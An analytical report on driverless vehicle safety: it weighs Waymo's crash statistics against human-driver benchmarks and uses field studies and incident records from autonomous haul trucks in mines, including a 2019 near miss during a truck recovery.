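Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires the number of driverless crashes, the miles driven and a crash rate for human drivers. The crash counts come from reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, issued in 2021 by the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A company must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025 almost any contact qualified, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA then set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers.

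Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. In the study behind the summary, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Without adjusting for the difference in reporting, Waymo's cars appear to have crashed over 80% more often than people.

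Researchers get round this in two ways. Waymo counts only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 64 of the 372 crashes met or might have met that standard. That is a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% range: 60% to 75%).

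To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and annual mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32% that police never record. It doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, that part of the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

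Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they use the wrong unit. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless-car company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashed, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the company look more than 70% worse relative to human drivers than it is.

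### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo updates its figures every quarter. The table combines its newest release, its previous release (data to March), and the results that Waymo (2026) announced in March from data to the end of 2025. The expected and observed numbers of serious crashes are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Data to | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes observed | Reduction | Reduction in airbag crashes |
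|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | About 38 | 3 | 92% | 83% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 82% |

The serious-injury figure improved because the cars drove another 100 million miles while the number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three. That number may still rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

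The airbag figure has stayed nearly the same for much longer. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported that by the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had been in 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, 83% fewer than the 78 expected of human drivers. Since then the fleet has entered new cities and driven about six times as far in total, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few familiar streets.

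For injuries of any severity, Waymo's page reports 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. In a September post, Waymo restated this as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury, assuming that each crash injures at least one person. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of crashes drops from about 1,024 to 696 and the difference from 841 to about 513, although the reduction is still 74%.

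Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions that Teoh and colleagues thought worth reporting to police, another driver hit the Waymo in 13 and the Waymo hit another vehicle in two. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said the cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do.

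### The range around three crashes

Three is a small number to base a percentage on. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly k crashes is:

e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A fleet could easily have three serious crashes over this distance whether its true average is two or five. Given three crashes, the usual 95% range for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 0.62, and so would three or fewer if it were 8.77.

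For the data to March, 0.62 and 8.77 are 1% and 18% of the 50 crashes expected, so the reduction is between about 82% and 99%. For the data to June, with 58 expected, it is between 85% and 99%. Airbag crashes are more common, so the range for them is narrower. Waymo's cars were in 80 where human drivers would have been in about 437, so the reduction is between 77% and 85%.

These ranges account for chance in Waymo's crash count but assume that the human benchmark is exact, which it is not. But even at the top of the range, 8.77 crashes, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

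### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not yet driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. The IIHS data allow a rough check. In the study areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about 1.1 over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove in the study period. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have none over that distance a third of the time.

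Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives about six. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths and contains three cases, so its cars have been in at most three fatal crashes, unless a late police report adds a case. At least one crash was fatal: in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle.

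| Waymo's fatal crashes to June 2026 | Chance that drivers with the human rate would have so few |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

A total of one would be fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, while three would be weak evidence. Six is probably too high for human drivers on Waymo's streets, because the IIHS areas include many faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal. A lower figure for human drivers would weaken the evidence in every row, so Waymo's caution seems right.

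If Waymo's cars had exactly half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would need to drive roughly 900 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. That would take about three more years at Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026.

The national death rate is easy to misuse here because it counts people killed, while the IIHS figure counts vehicles involved, and because it includes freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over Waymo's distance.

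Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of mistake that people make and the software doesn't, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

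### Who wrote and funded the studies

Waymo researchers wrote the two main journal papers, both peer-reviewed and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.1 million miles. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo uses the same methods for the crash data it posts online each quarter, so reviewers have checked the methods but not each new set of numbers.

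The insurance studies are not fully independent of Waymo. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, led them in collaboration with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also signed Waymo's 2024 crash paper, as did four of the second study's six, and Waymo published the second study. The studies' advantage is that they count liability claims, which exist because somebody asked for money, regardless of what Waymo wrote in its crash reports.

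| Study | Miles | Result | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes | Waymo |
| Follow-up, 2025 | 56.7 million | Largest reduction at junctions | Waymo |
| First insurance study | 3.8 million | 76% fewer property claims, no injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |
| Second insurance study | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |
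| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS |

The IIHS study is the best answer to the complaint that Waymo evaluates its own safety. IIHS paid for it, and insurers lose money if they misjudge which cars crash. However, it is still a preprint, and its main step relied on the judgement of three researchers, who set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 reports as too minor. They would have to be wrong about 139 of those for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. As a check, they looked at how often the federal files recorded police involvement. Across all companies, the files recorded it for 16% of the crashes they had set aside and 68% of those they had judged reportable, so their judgements were imperfect but far from arbitrary.

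A more serious weakness may be that operators write the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to extract facts from the same kind of report. Contact-point data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text because it tended to follow the operator's wording. When Jang used the contact data alone, automated cars were still the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes only about an eighth as often as human drivers, so the operators' wording doesn't explain away the IIHS result for rear-end crashes.

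Every study that gives a rate for Waymo also depends on the company's own mileage. Data from California allow a partial check. The California total on Waymo's safety page rose by 30.6 million miles between March and June, in line with the 33.3 million the company reported to the state regulator for the following quarter. Waymo supplied both figures, but it was required to report the second, and the regulator can revoke its permit.

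Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurance trade association NAMIC is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of claims before its members price automated miles differently. The request is reasonable even if Waymo's cars are as safe as they appear, because sensors in the bumper can make even a rare crash expensive to repair.

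### Which drivers and which roads

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, looking at their phones or driving old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* argues that new cars with driver-assistance features would be a better comparison. The second insurance study made roughly that comparison, using vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study's results as reductions of 86% in property claims and 90% in injury claims, each two percentage points smaller than against all drivers. Newer cars alone would therefore close little of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

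Nobody has a good benchmark for sober and attentive drivers, because there are no records of how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues regard the average driver and the good driver as benchmarks for two different questions. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how replacing today's driving would affect injuries. A city deciding whether to accept a particular kind of crash might prefer to use the good driver as its benchmark.

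Professional drivers are a third possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven ride-hailing trips. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, and Cruise's was well above it. The study is old and small, covering only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but it gives a reason not to treat Waymo's record as typical of driverless cars.

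Differences in the roads driven also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo answers that its benchmark is already weighted by where its cars drive, district by district. This is a good answer, but the result then depends on the weighting, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure is 1.27, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. More than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers are in San Francisco. If the benchmark for serious crashes there were too high by the same factor, the expected total would fall from 58 to about 34. The reduction would then be 91%, with a range of 75% to 98%.

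Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher at night and 41% of its police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Weather may bias it in Waymo's favour, because human drivers are still on the road in storms that lead a robotaxi company to suspend service.

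None of these results applies to freeways. Waymo and IIHS both excluded freeways from the human data, and Waymo says it has driven too little on them for a separate comparison. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas, and a collision at 65 mph is much more dangerous than one at 25 mph.

Many driverless cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Among crashes that were police-reportable or more severe, Jang found that 44% caused an injury when someone was in the automated car, compared with 14% when it was empty and 66% for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo's best counterevidence is that airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes, even though its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

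For someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, the crash rate per mile with a rider is more relevant than the rate across all miles. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles were empty. If that share held everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a rider, still around 66% below the human benchmark.

Crash statistics almost entirely omit the effects of blocked traffic. They count a crash in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo, but not a delay to a fire engine or a collision between two other cars trying to get round the Waymo. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, to be consistent with police data, which also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The omission still probably favours the driverless car, because people drive round most obstacles, while a driverless car may wait for help. California's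 new reports on immobilised vehicles should show more clearly how large the problem is.

### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for a careful comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't know how far the vehicles had driven. They also report that nearly all the written accounts in the federal files contained redactions and that companies had blacked out some completely. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redacted federal records of fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems in ordinary Teslas. These records are separate from the robotaxi record.

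The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 reported crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis between July 2025 and September 2026. A safety monitor was on board in 19 of them, and the other 24 happened over nearly two million driverless miles, or about 12 per million. Waymo's rate was lower, at 7.4 per million, even though it was recorded under an older and broader reporting rule, so Tesla's cars may crash more often. The comparison is uncertain because IIHS had already removed car park incidents from Waymo's figure and 24 crashes is a small sample.

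Tesla's rate of reported driverless crashes fell from over 20 per million miles up to late July to about nine per million since. The cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July, with nine reported crashes, and have had 15 more since. Motorhead sees a deterioration because reported crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster than crashes.

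The claim in Motorhead's title is not well supported for the driverless cars either. The article mentions one injury crash among the 24. Human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes over two million miles at Waymo's benchmark for Austin, and about three at the uncorrected IIHS rate for the same city. Tesla's count is lower than both, but one crash is too few to show that its cars are safer than people.

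The federal order covers American roads, so none of these comparisons includes Baidu, Pony AI or WeRide in China. A similar study there would need to compare each company with human drivers in the districts where it operates, using Chinese police or insurance records rather than American crash rates. Baidu's 34 million kilometres in a quarter would be more than enough driving to measure its rate of injury crashes.

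### The car and its remote staff

All of these records describe the combined performance of the cars and the people who support them. Waymo says on its page that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely. When a car stops at a confusing junction, requests advice and then crosses without a collision, the safety record includes the miles but not the advice. Two fleets could therefore have the same crash rate even if one needed advice every five miles and the other every 5,000.

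A developer could make its cars more cautious, so that they stop and request help from remote staff whenever a scene looks odd. Collisions would probably fall, but the remote staff would have more work.

The federal crash report form does little to distinguish what the car did from what its staff did. For the driver of a car that can ask for remote assistance, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". The form doesn't distinguish between staff advising a car and staff steering it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who or what was in control immediately before impact, with separate entries for remote driving and remote assistance.

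Tesla's reports show why this would be useful. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the company began removing its monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also reports that Tesla's July filings included one crash formally classed as a remote-operator collision. But in two of Motorhead's five cases, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the relevant field and mentioned one only in the written account. Motorhead found no cases of remote driving in more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports. This fits what those companies told Senator Markey, but it doesn't show how often a worker had given advice shortly before a crash.

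The files contain one indirect sign of human work, in their records of which vehicles needed a tow. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed one, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Jang doubts that damage explains the difference, because the automated car was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it. The likelier reason is that a human driver can often drive a dented car home, but a driverless car that can't resume automated driving has to wait for someone to collect it.

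## Field studies and incident records from driverless mines

Mining companies have run large driverless vehicles for longer than taxi companies have, on private roads where they control access. The vehicles no longer need anyone in the cab, but the mines still need control-room staff, excavator operators, road crews and technicians. In the most detailed field study, from Western Australia, driverless trucks had almost as many recorded incidents per hour as manned ones, but very few injuries. Some of the most dangerous moments came when people had to deal with a truck that had stopped.

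### One haul cycle

Before a truck moves, surveyors measure the pit and load its shape into a digital model of the mine. A control-room worker called a builder draws lanes in the model, and a controller oversees the software that sends each truck to an excavator and then to a dump site.

A driverless truck follows its lane by satellite positioning. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes a system that gives one truck at a time permission to use a section of road. Manned vehicles in the same area carry a screen showing where the trucks are and which sections they have permission to use. The system also tracks the manned vehicles, such as graders, so a truck can slow down before crossing their path.

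The truck reverses into place beside the excavator at the loading face. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, a positioning unit on the excavator's boom gives the truck the bucket's position. When the truck is full, it drives off and the network sends in the next one in the queue.

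On the way to the dump, the truck follows the speed limits in the model. The trucks that Pascoe and colleagues studied could not detect wet roads, so a person had to notice the rain and set a slow zone. They also could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider, and stopped for either one until a person cleared them to proceed.

The lane into the crusher is fixed, but the edge of a waste dump moves every few loads, so surveyors have to keep updating the model. If a truck fails to finish dumping, a controller can order it to tip. The controller must first check the crusher's traffic light, and trucks sometimes tipped on red because a controller had not done so.

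Finally, when the truck needs fuel, it parks itself accurately beside the fuel bay, and a worker lifts the hose into place. Yimin has since automated this step with battery swapping for a fleet of up to 100 electric trucks. A senior adviser quoted by Mining Technology says that each swap takes a little over five minutes and that more than 98% succeed. If 100 trucks each swapped twice a day, a 2% failure rate would mean four failed swaps a day, and somebody would presumably have to fix each one.

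### The people around the trucks

Most of the workers in this cycle did similar jobs when the trucks had drivers, but the trucks now depend on them for things a driver would have noticed. The incidents in the table come from Pascoe and colleagues and from Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper.

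| Worker | Task for the driverless trucks | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Assigns trucks, sets slow zones, clears trucks past objects | Told a truck to tip at a red light |
| Builder and surveyors | Keep the digital mine matched to the real one | Trucks reversed into material that nobody had surveyed |
| Excavator and dozer operators | Load the trucks and clear spilled rock | Lanes switched sides of the excavator and surprised dozer operators |
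| Water-cart and grader drivers | Keep dust down and roads smooth | A truck slid on an overwatered ramp |
| Light-vehicle drivers | Lock areas in the system before people work there | Forgot the lock, and trucks drove in |
| Field technicians | Recover, test and repair trucks | Drove a recovered truck into another one's path |

One failure occurs in a situation much like a robotaxi's request for remote assistance. A truck reversing on a dump detects a windrow, the bank of earth that stops vehicles going over the edge. If the windrow is missing from the digital model, a technician may see nothing in the way on screen and override the truck. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks had reversed over windrows after such overrides. The robotaxi companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but these trucks could be overridden even when they had correctly detected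 the obstacle.

### Satellite positioning, radar and learned software

Komatsu of Japan and Caterpillar of the United States built their systems around a surveyed map, precise satellite positioning, a radio network and a central computer that controls which truck may use each stretch of road. Radar or laser sensors on the trucks scan for objects that aren't on the map. BHP used Caterpillar's system at the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied. The trucks there couldn't distinguish between objects, which suggests that learned recognition played little part in their driving, at least up to 2018. A truck that stops for every object doesn't need to identify any of them, but it stops more often than necessary.

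This may be changing. InvestMETS's *EACON debut signals mining autonomy shift* reports that in 2025 Komatsu partnered with Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company that writes software for autonomous vehicles.

The newer Chinese systems use much more machine learning. YuGong, the system at Yimin, uses neural networks to pick out roads, road edges and trucks in camera images. When Chen and colleagues tested it against nine other networks on a set of mine images, it scored 81 out of 100 on road edges, and the best of the others scored 71. They also trained a network to predict how a truck will move in response to its controls, for use in a simulated copy of the mine. If the simulation predicts that a truck is about to roll over, the system stops the real truck or a person takes it over remotely.

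But YuGong also depends on detailed maps, satellite positioning, and roadside cameras and lidar that detect what a truck's own sensors can't. Its central scheduler takes precedence over the software on each truck. Chen and colleagues write that cooperation between machines can make up for weaknesses in the self-driving algorithms, and that essential work can continue in simple conditions even if a truck's own driving module fails. YuGong's record is therefore evidence about all the equipment at a site, of which the neural networks are only one part.

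EACON, the Chinese company that converts ordinary haul trucks, seems to be going further. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its software for predicting other vehicles' movements ranked first on two public leaderboards run on Waymo's data. The company is also introducing end-to-end learning. It has deployed trucks on a public 4G network, and at a mine in Hainan where disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade satellite positioning for several hours a day. Trucks there must tolerate poorer positioning than the older designs were built for. This is the company's own account to its investors, and the leaderboard rankings don't measure how often a truck in a mine needs human help.

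### How many trucks each controller supports

The most specific figure for a supervision ratio in a mine comes from one controller, whom Pascoe interviewed for a doctoral thesis and whom Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. The controller said that one person looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder alongside. This is close to the rough estimate of 23 moving cars for each of Waymo's remote workers, but the jobs differ. Waymo's staff respond to requests from cars that plan their own trips, while the mine controller also plans the trucks' work, talks to field crews by radio and telephone, and deals with slides and network faults.

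A controller with 25 trucks can give each one at most 2.4 minutes of attention an hour. The controller called the work relentless and contrasted it with a manned mine, where 40 drivers could think for themselves.

Automation still removes a lot of labour. Filling one post around the clock takes about four people on 42-hour weeks, so 25 manned trucks need around 100 drivers, while two control-room posts need eight people. The mine also has to hire technicians for the sensors and the network, so the saving is smaller than 92 jobs, but probably still large.

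Other mining machines need closer supervision.

| Machine | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless haul truck | About 25 per controller, plus a builder | Plans work, clears objects, handles faults |
| Semi-autonomous dozer | Up to 4 | Drives the first push, then reconnects after at most 12 passes |
| Automated drill rig | 3 at one workstation | Supervises drilling and takes control when needed |

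Even if nothing goes wrong, an operator has to reconnect to a dozer after every 12 passes. Haul trucks have no such requirement, and none of the studies counts how often controllers step in. The incident records give a lower bound. Pascoe and colleagues found 866 recorded incidents per million driverless hours, or one every 1,155 hours. For 25 trucks running day and night, that is about one incident every two days. Controllers must be intervening far more often than this, because setting a slow zone or clearing a truck past a harmless object doesn't normally count as an incident.

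Control-room research suggests that some mines have cut staff too far. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite Penelope Chirgwin, who studied several control rooms in 2021. Controllers who had worked in both conventional and automated mines had expected automation to make their work easier, but found that it made it harder. Some worked beyond their 12-hour shifts, and it was not uncommon for controllers to go six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could take over. They also had to write reports by hand on things the fleet software had already recorded. Mines had trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, which increased the load on those who stayed. Mines can run at a ratio of 25 to one under these conditions, but they may not be able to sustain it safely.

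EACON had over 3,100 active trucks and 691 employees at the end of June 2026, or about 4.5 trucks per employee. InvestMETS's slightly older figures, 2,500 trucks and 730 employees, give 3.4. These ratios don't measure how many trucks each person supervises, because EACON's employees include software developers and sales staff, and its customers provide many of the people who work around the trucks. About 2,500 of the 3,100 trucks are in fleets that customers supply, an arrangement that EACON says needs fewer of its own staff on site. Some of the increase from 3.4 to 4.5 may therefore come from shifting work to customers' employees.

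### Productivity at Yimin

Chen and colleagues ran five 220-tonne trucks, an electric shovel and a bulldozer at Yimin over a long period and compared them with human-operated equipment.

| Measure | Human drivers | YuGong |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time | 300 seconds | 265 seconds |
| Unloading time | 180 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Top speed, empty | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Top speed, loaded | 30 km/h | 33 km/h |
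| Maximum trips per truck per day | 26 | 35 |

Most of the 35% increase in trips comes from faster trips, and the rest from longer operating hours. Human crews lose two hours a day to shift changes and make 26 trips in the remaining 22 hours, or one about every 51 minutes. The driverless trucks make 35 trips in 24 hours, or one about every 41 minutes. At the old pace, the extra two hours would add 2.4 of the nine additional trips. The other 6.6 come from saving almost ten minutes on each trip, and loading and unloading account for less than one of those minutes.

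Most of the gain must therefore come from faster driving and less waiting. The mine allowed the driverless trucks to go faster than manned ones, by a third when they were empty. This is a benefit of the system if it can safely control a truck at speeds the mine would not allow a driver. But a manned fleet with the same speed limits would also have made more trips, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the driving from the effect of the higher limits. The figures are also daily maximums, and the trucks slow down in snow or thick dust.

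Chen and colleagues also report that the system used over 12% less fuel per tonne, and say that it can run for 24 hours "without any human intervention". They don't define an intervention or say on how many days the system ran without one. Their design allows remote takeovers, and the scheduler needs people to decide what to mine. The claim is plausible for five trucks on a well-prepared route if it means that nobody had to take over the driving, but much less plausible if every instruction from a control room counts as an intervention.

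The system has since covered over 4.1 million kilometres at more than 30 mines without a "major" accident, another term that Chen and colleagues do not define. Several of them list an affiliation with Waytous, an autonomous mining company, so an independent count of stoppages would be valuable.

Higher output has not yet made EACON profitable. In the first half of 2026, it made a gross loss of 10% of revenue on the fleets it supplied itself and a gross margin of 32% where customers supplied the trucks. Owning trucks is expensive with or without drivers, so the loss is weak evidence about labour. But it is a reason not to assume that 35% more trips makes haulage 35% cheaper.

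### What 998 incidents show

Pascoe and colleagues reviewed the safety database of one Western Australian mine for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when it changed from manned to driverless haulage. They found 998 haul truck incidents. Manned trucks had 566 (968 per million hours) and driverless trucks had 432 (866 per million hours).

The incident rate for driverless trucks is 11% lower than for manned trucks, but chance could explain the difference. If incidents happen independently, the 95% range for the difference runs from 21% lower to 1% higher. However, the two totals contain very different events. The rates in the table below use driving hours inferred from the published totals, about 585,000 for manned trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones.

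| Type of incident | Manned trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Slide or lane breach | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| Proximity alert or sudden stop for an object | No such category | – | 149 | 299 |

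Injuries were 97% less frequent in the driverless fleet than in the manned fleet, and contact with other machines was 71% less frequent. Drivers had mostly hurt their backs, necks and shoulders when an excavator dropped rock into the tray or the truck hit a rough patch of road, and driverless trucks have nobody on board to be injured this way. The manned fleet had 74 failures to give way to another haul truck, while the driverless fleet had none because software controls which vehicles may use the road.

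On the other hand, driverless trucks left their lanes far more often than trucks with drivers. Some did so after losing the radio network and braking at once. Others braked hard at the start of a 20 km/h zone, or slid on a wet road that a driver would have taken more slowly. Part of the difference probably comes from recording, since the control system detects whenever a truck crosses the edge of its lane, while a driver who drifts half a metre and corrects it has little reason to report it. In many of the incidents in the last row of the table, the truck detected a danger and stopped, as it should.

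Errors in the database also caused undercounting. Pascoe and colleagues at first missed a number of driverless incidents because staff had filed them under financial impact instead of safety. When a truck with nobody aboard hits something, staff may see only a repair cost, even if a similar collision could injure someone.

### The 90% fall at Jimblebar

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar and cite the same study for a very different result, a fall of more than 90% in the overall incident rate. The 11% figure comes from comparing driverless with manned trucks across the whole period, while the 90% figure comes from comparing the entire site in 2018 with the entire site in 2014, regardless of whether vehicles were manned.

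The site's yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours. The rate rose before it fell, and nearly all of the net drop came in the final year. Replacing manned trucks with driverless ones can't explain the drop by itself, because a complete switch would cut incidents by only 11% at the two fleets' average rates. Either the driverless trucks had become much better by 2018, or something else changed, such as what staff recorded or how the mine counted hours.

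The published rates also contain an error. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the site over the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible if both calculations use the same incidents and hours. The incident counts are probably more reliable than the rates. A considerable error in the hours would not account for the fall in injuries, but it would make both the 11% and the 90% figures unreliable.

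Rio Tinto told an industry forum in 2023 that its driverless sites had about a tenth as many collision near misses as its manned ones. This gives some further support to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' view that collision risk is markedly lower at driverless mines. The figure is the company's own, but it fits the drop in contact between machines at Jimblebar better than the 11% figure does.

### A near miss during a recovery

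WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains how two stopped trucks at a Western Australian mine started to drive away on 29 December 2019 when two workers went to collect them.

A trailer carrying communications equipment failed, which weakened the radio network in part of the pit. Two driverless trucks stopped, and staff assumed they had lost their connection and sent two workers to drive them out by hand. The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because manned vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system had placed a protective zone, or "safety bubble", that held the trucks in place.

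The trucks were in what the operators call exception mode, in which a truck waits for a problem to clear and may then carry on. A truck is safe to approach only when someone has suspended it. Lights on the truck show its mode, but the workers didn't notice them. Everyone believed the trucks could not restart, so somebody gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

When staff deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its connection, its safety bubble, which had kept the trucks stopped, disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command just as the two workers were about to climb aboard. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

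The trucks' software worked as designed. The workers and controllers misunderstood why the trucks had stopped, and a step that seemed reasonable on that understanding removed the only thing keeping the trucks still. WorkSafe WA adds that earlier network faults may have made staff less wary, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to board. The regulator asked mines to ensure that workers in the field can recognise when a truck is in a safe state, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. Remote driving has its own dangers on public roads, but here it would have kept two people away from trucks weighing hundreds of tonnes.

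The episode is also relevant to Bainbridge's argument about automation, because people had to act when the system's behaviour was hardest to understand.

### Rain, water carts and lost connections

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues read 53 summaries that the state regulator published about driverless-truck incidents between January 2010 and May 2021. The summaries are useful for seeing how the trucks fail, but they can't give an accident rate because the regulator chose which incidents to publish and the fleet grew greatly over the period.

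Ten of the 53 incidents involved a loss of grip on a wet road. On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty truck slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one, and the two collided. BHP blamed the rain. In February 2020, again after rain, a truck ran into the back of another on a ramp. In 2018, a truck slid sideways down a ramp, reached dry ground and rolled over.

Water from the mine's own carts can also make trucks lose grip. In 2017 a truck descending a ramp at 47 km/h lost grip, braked, left its path and then braked harder, which sent it sliding into a windrow. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reasonably question the design, because emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide.

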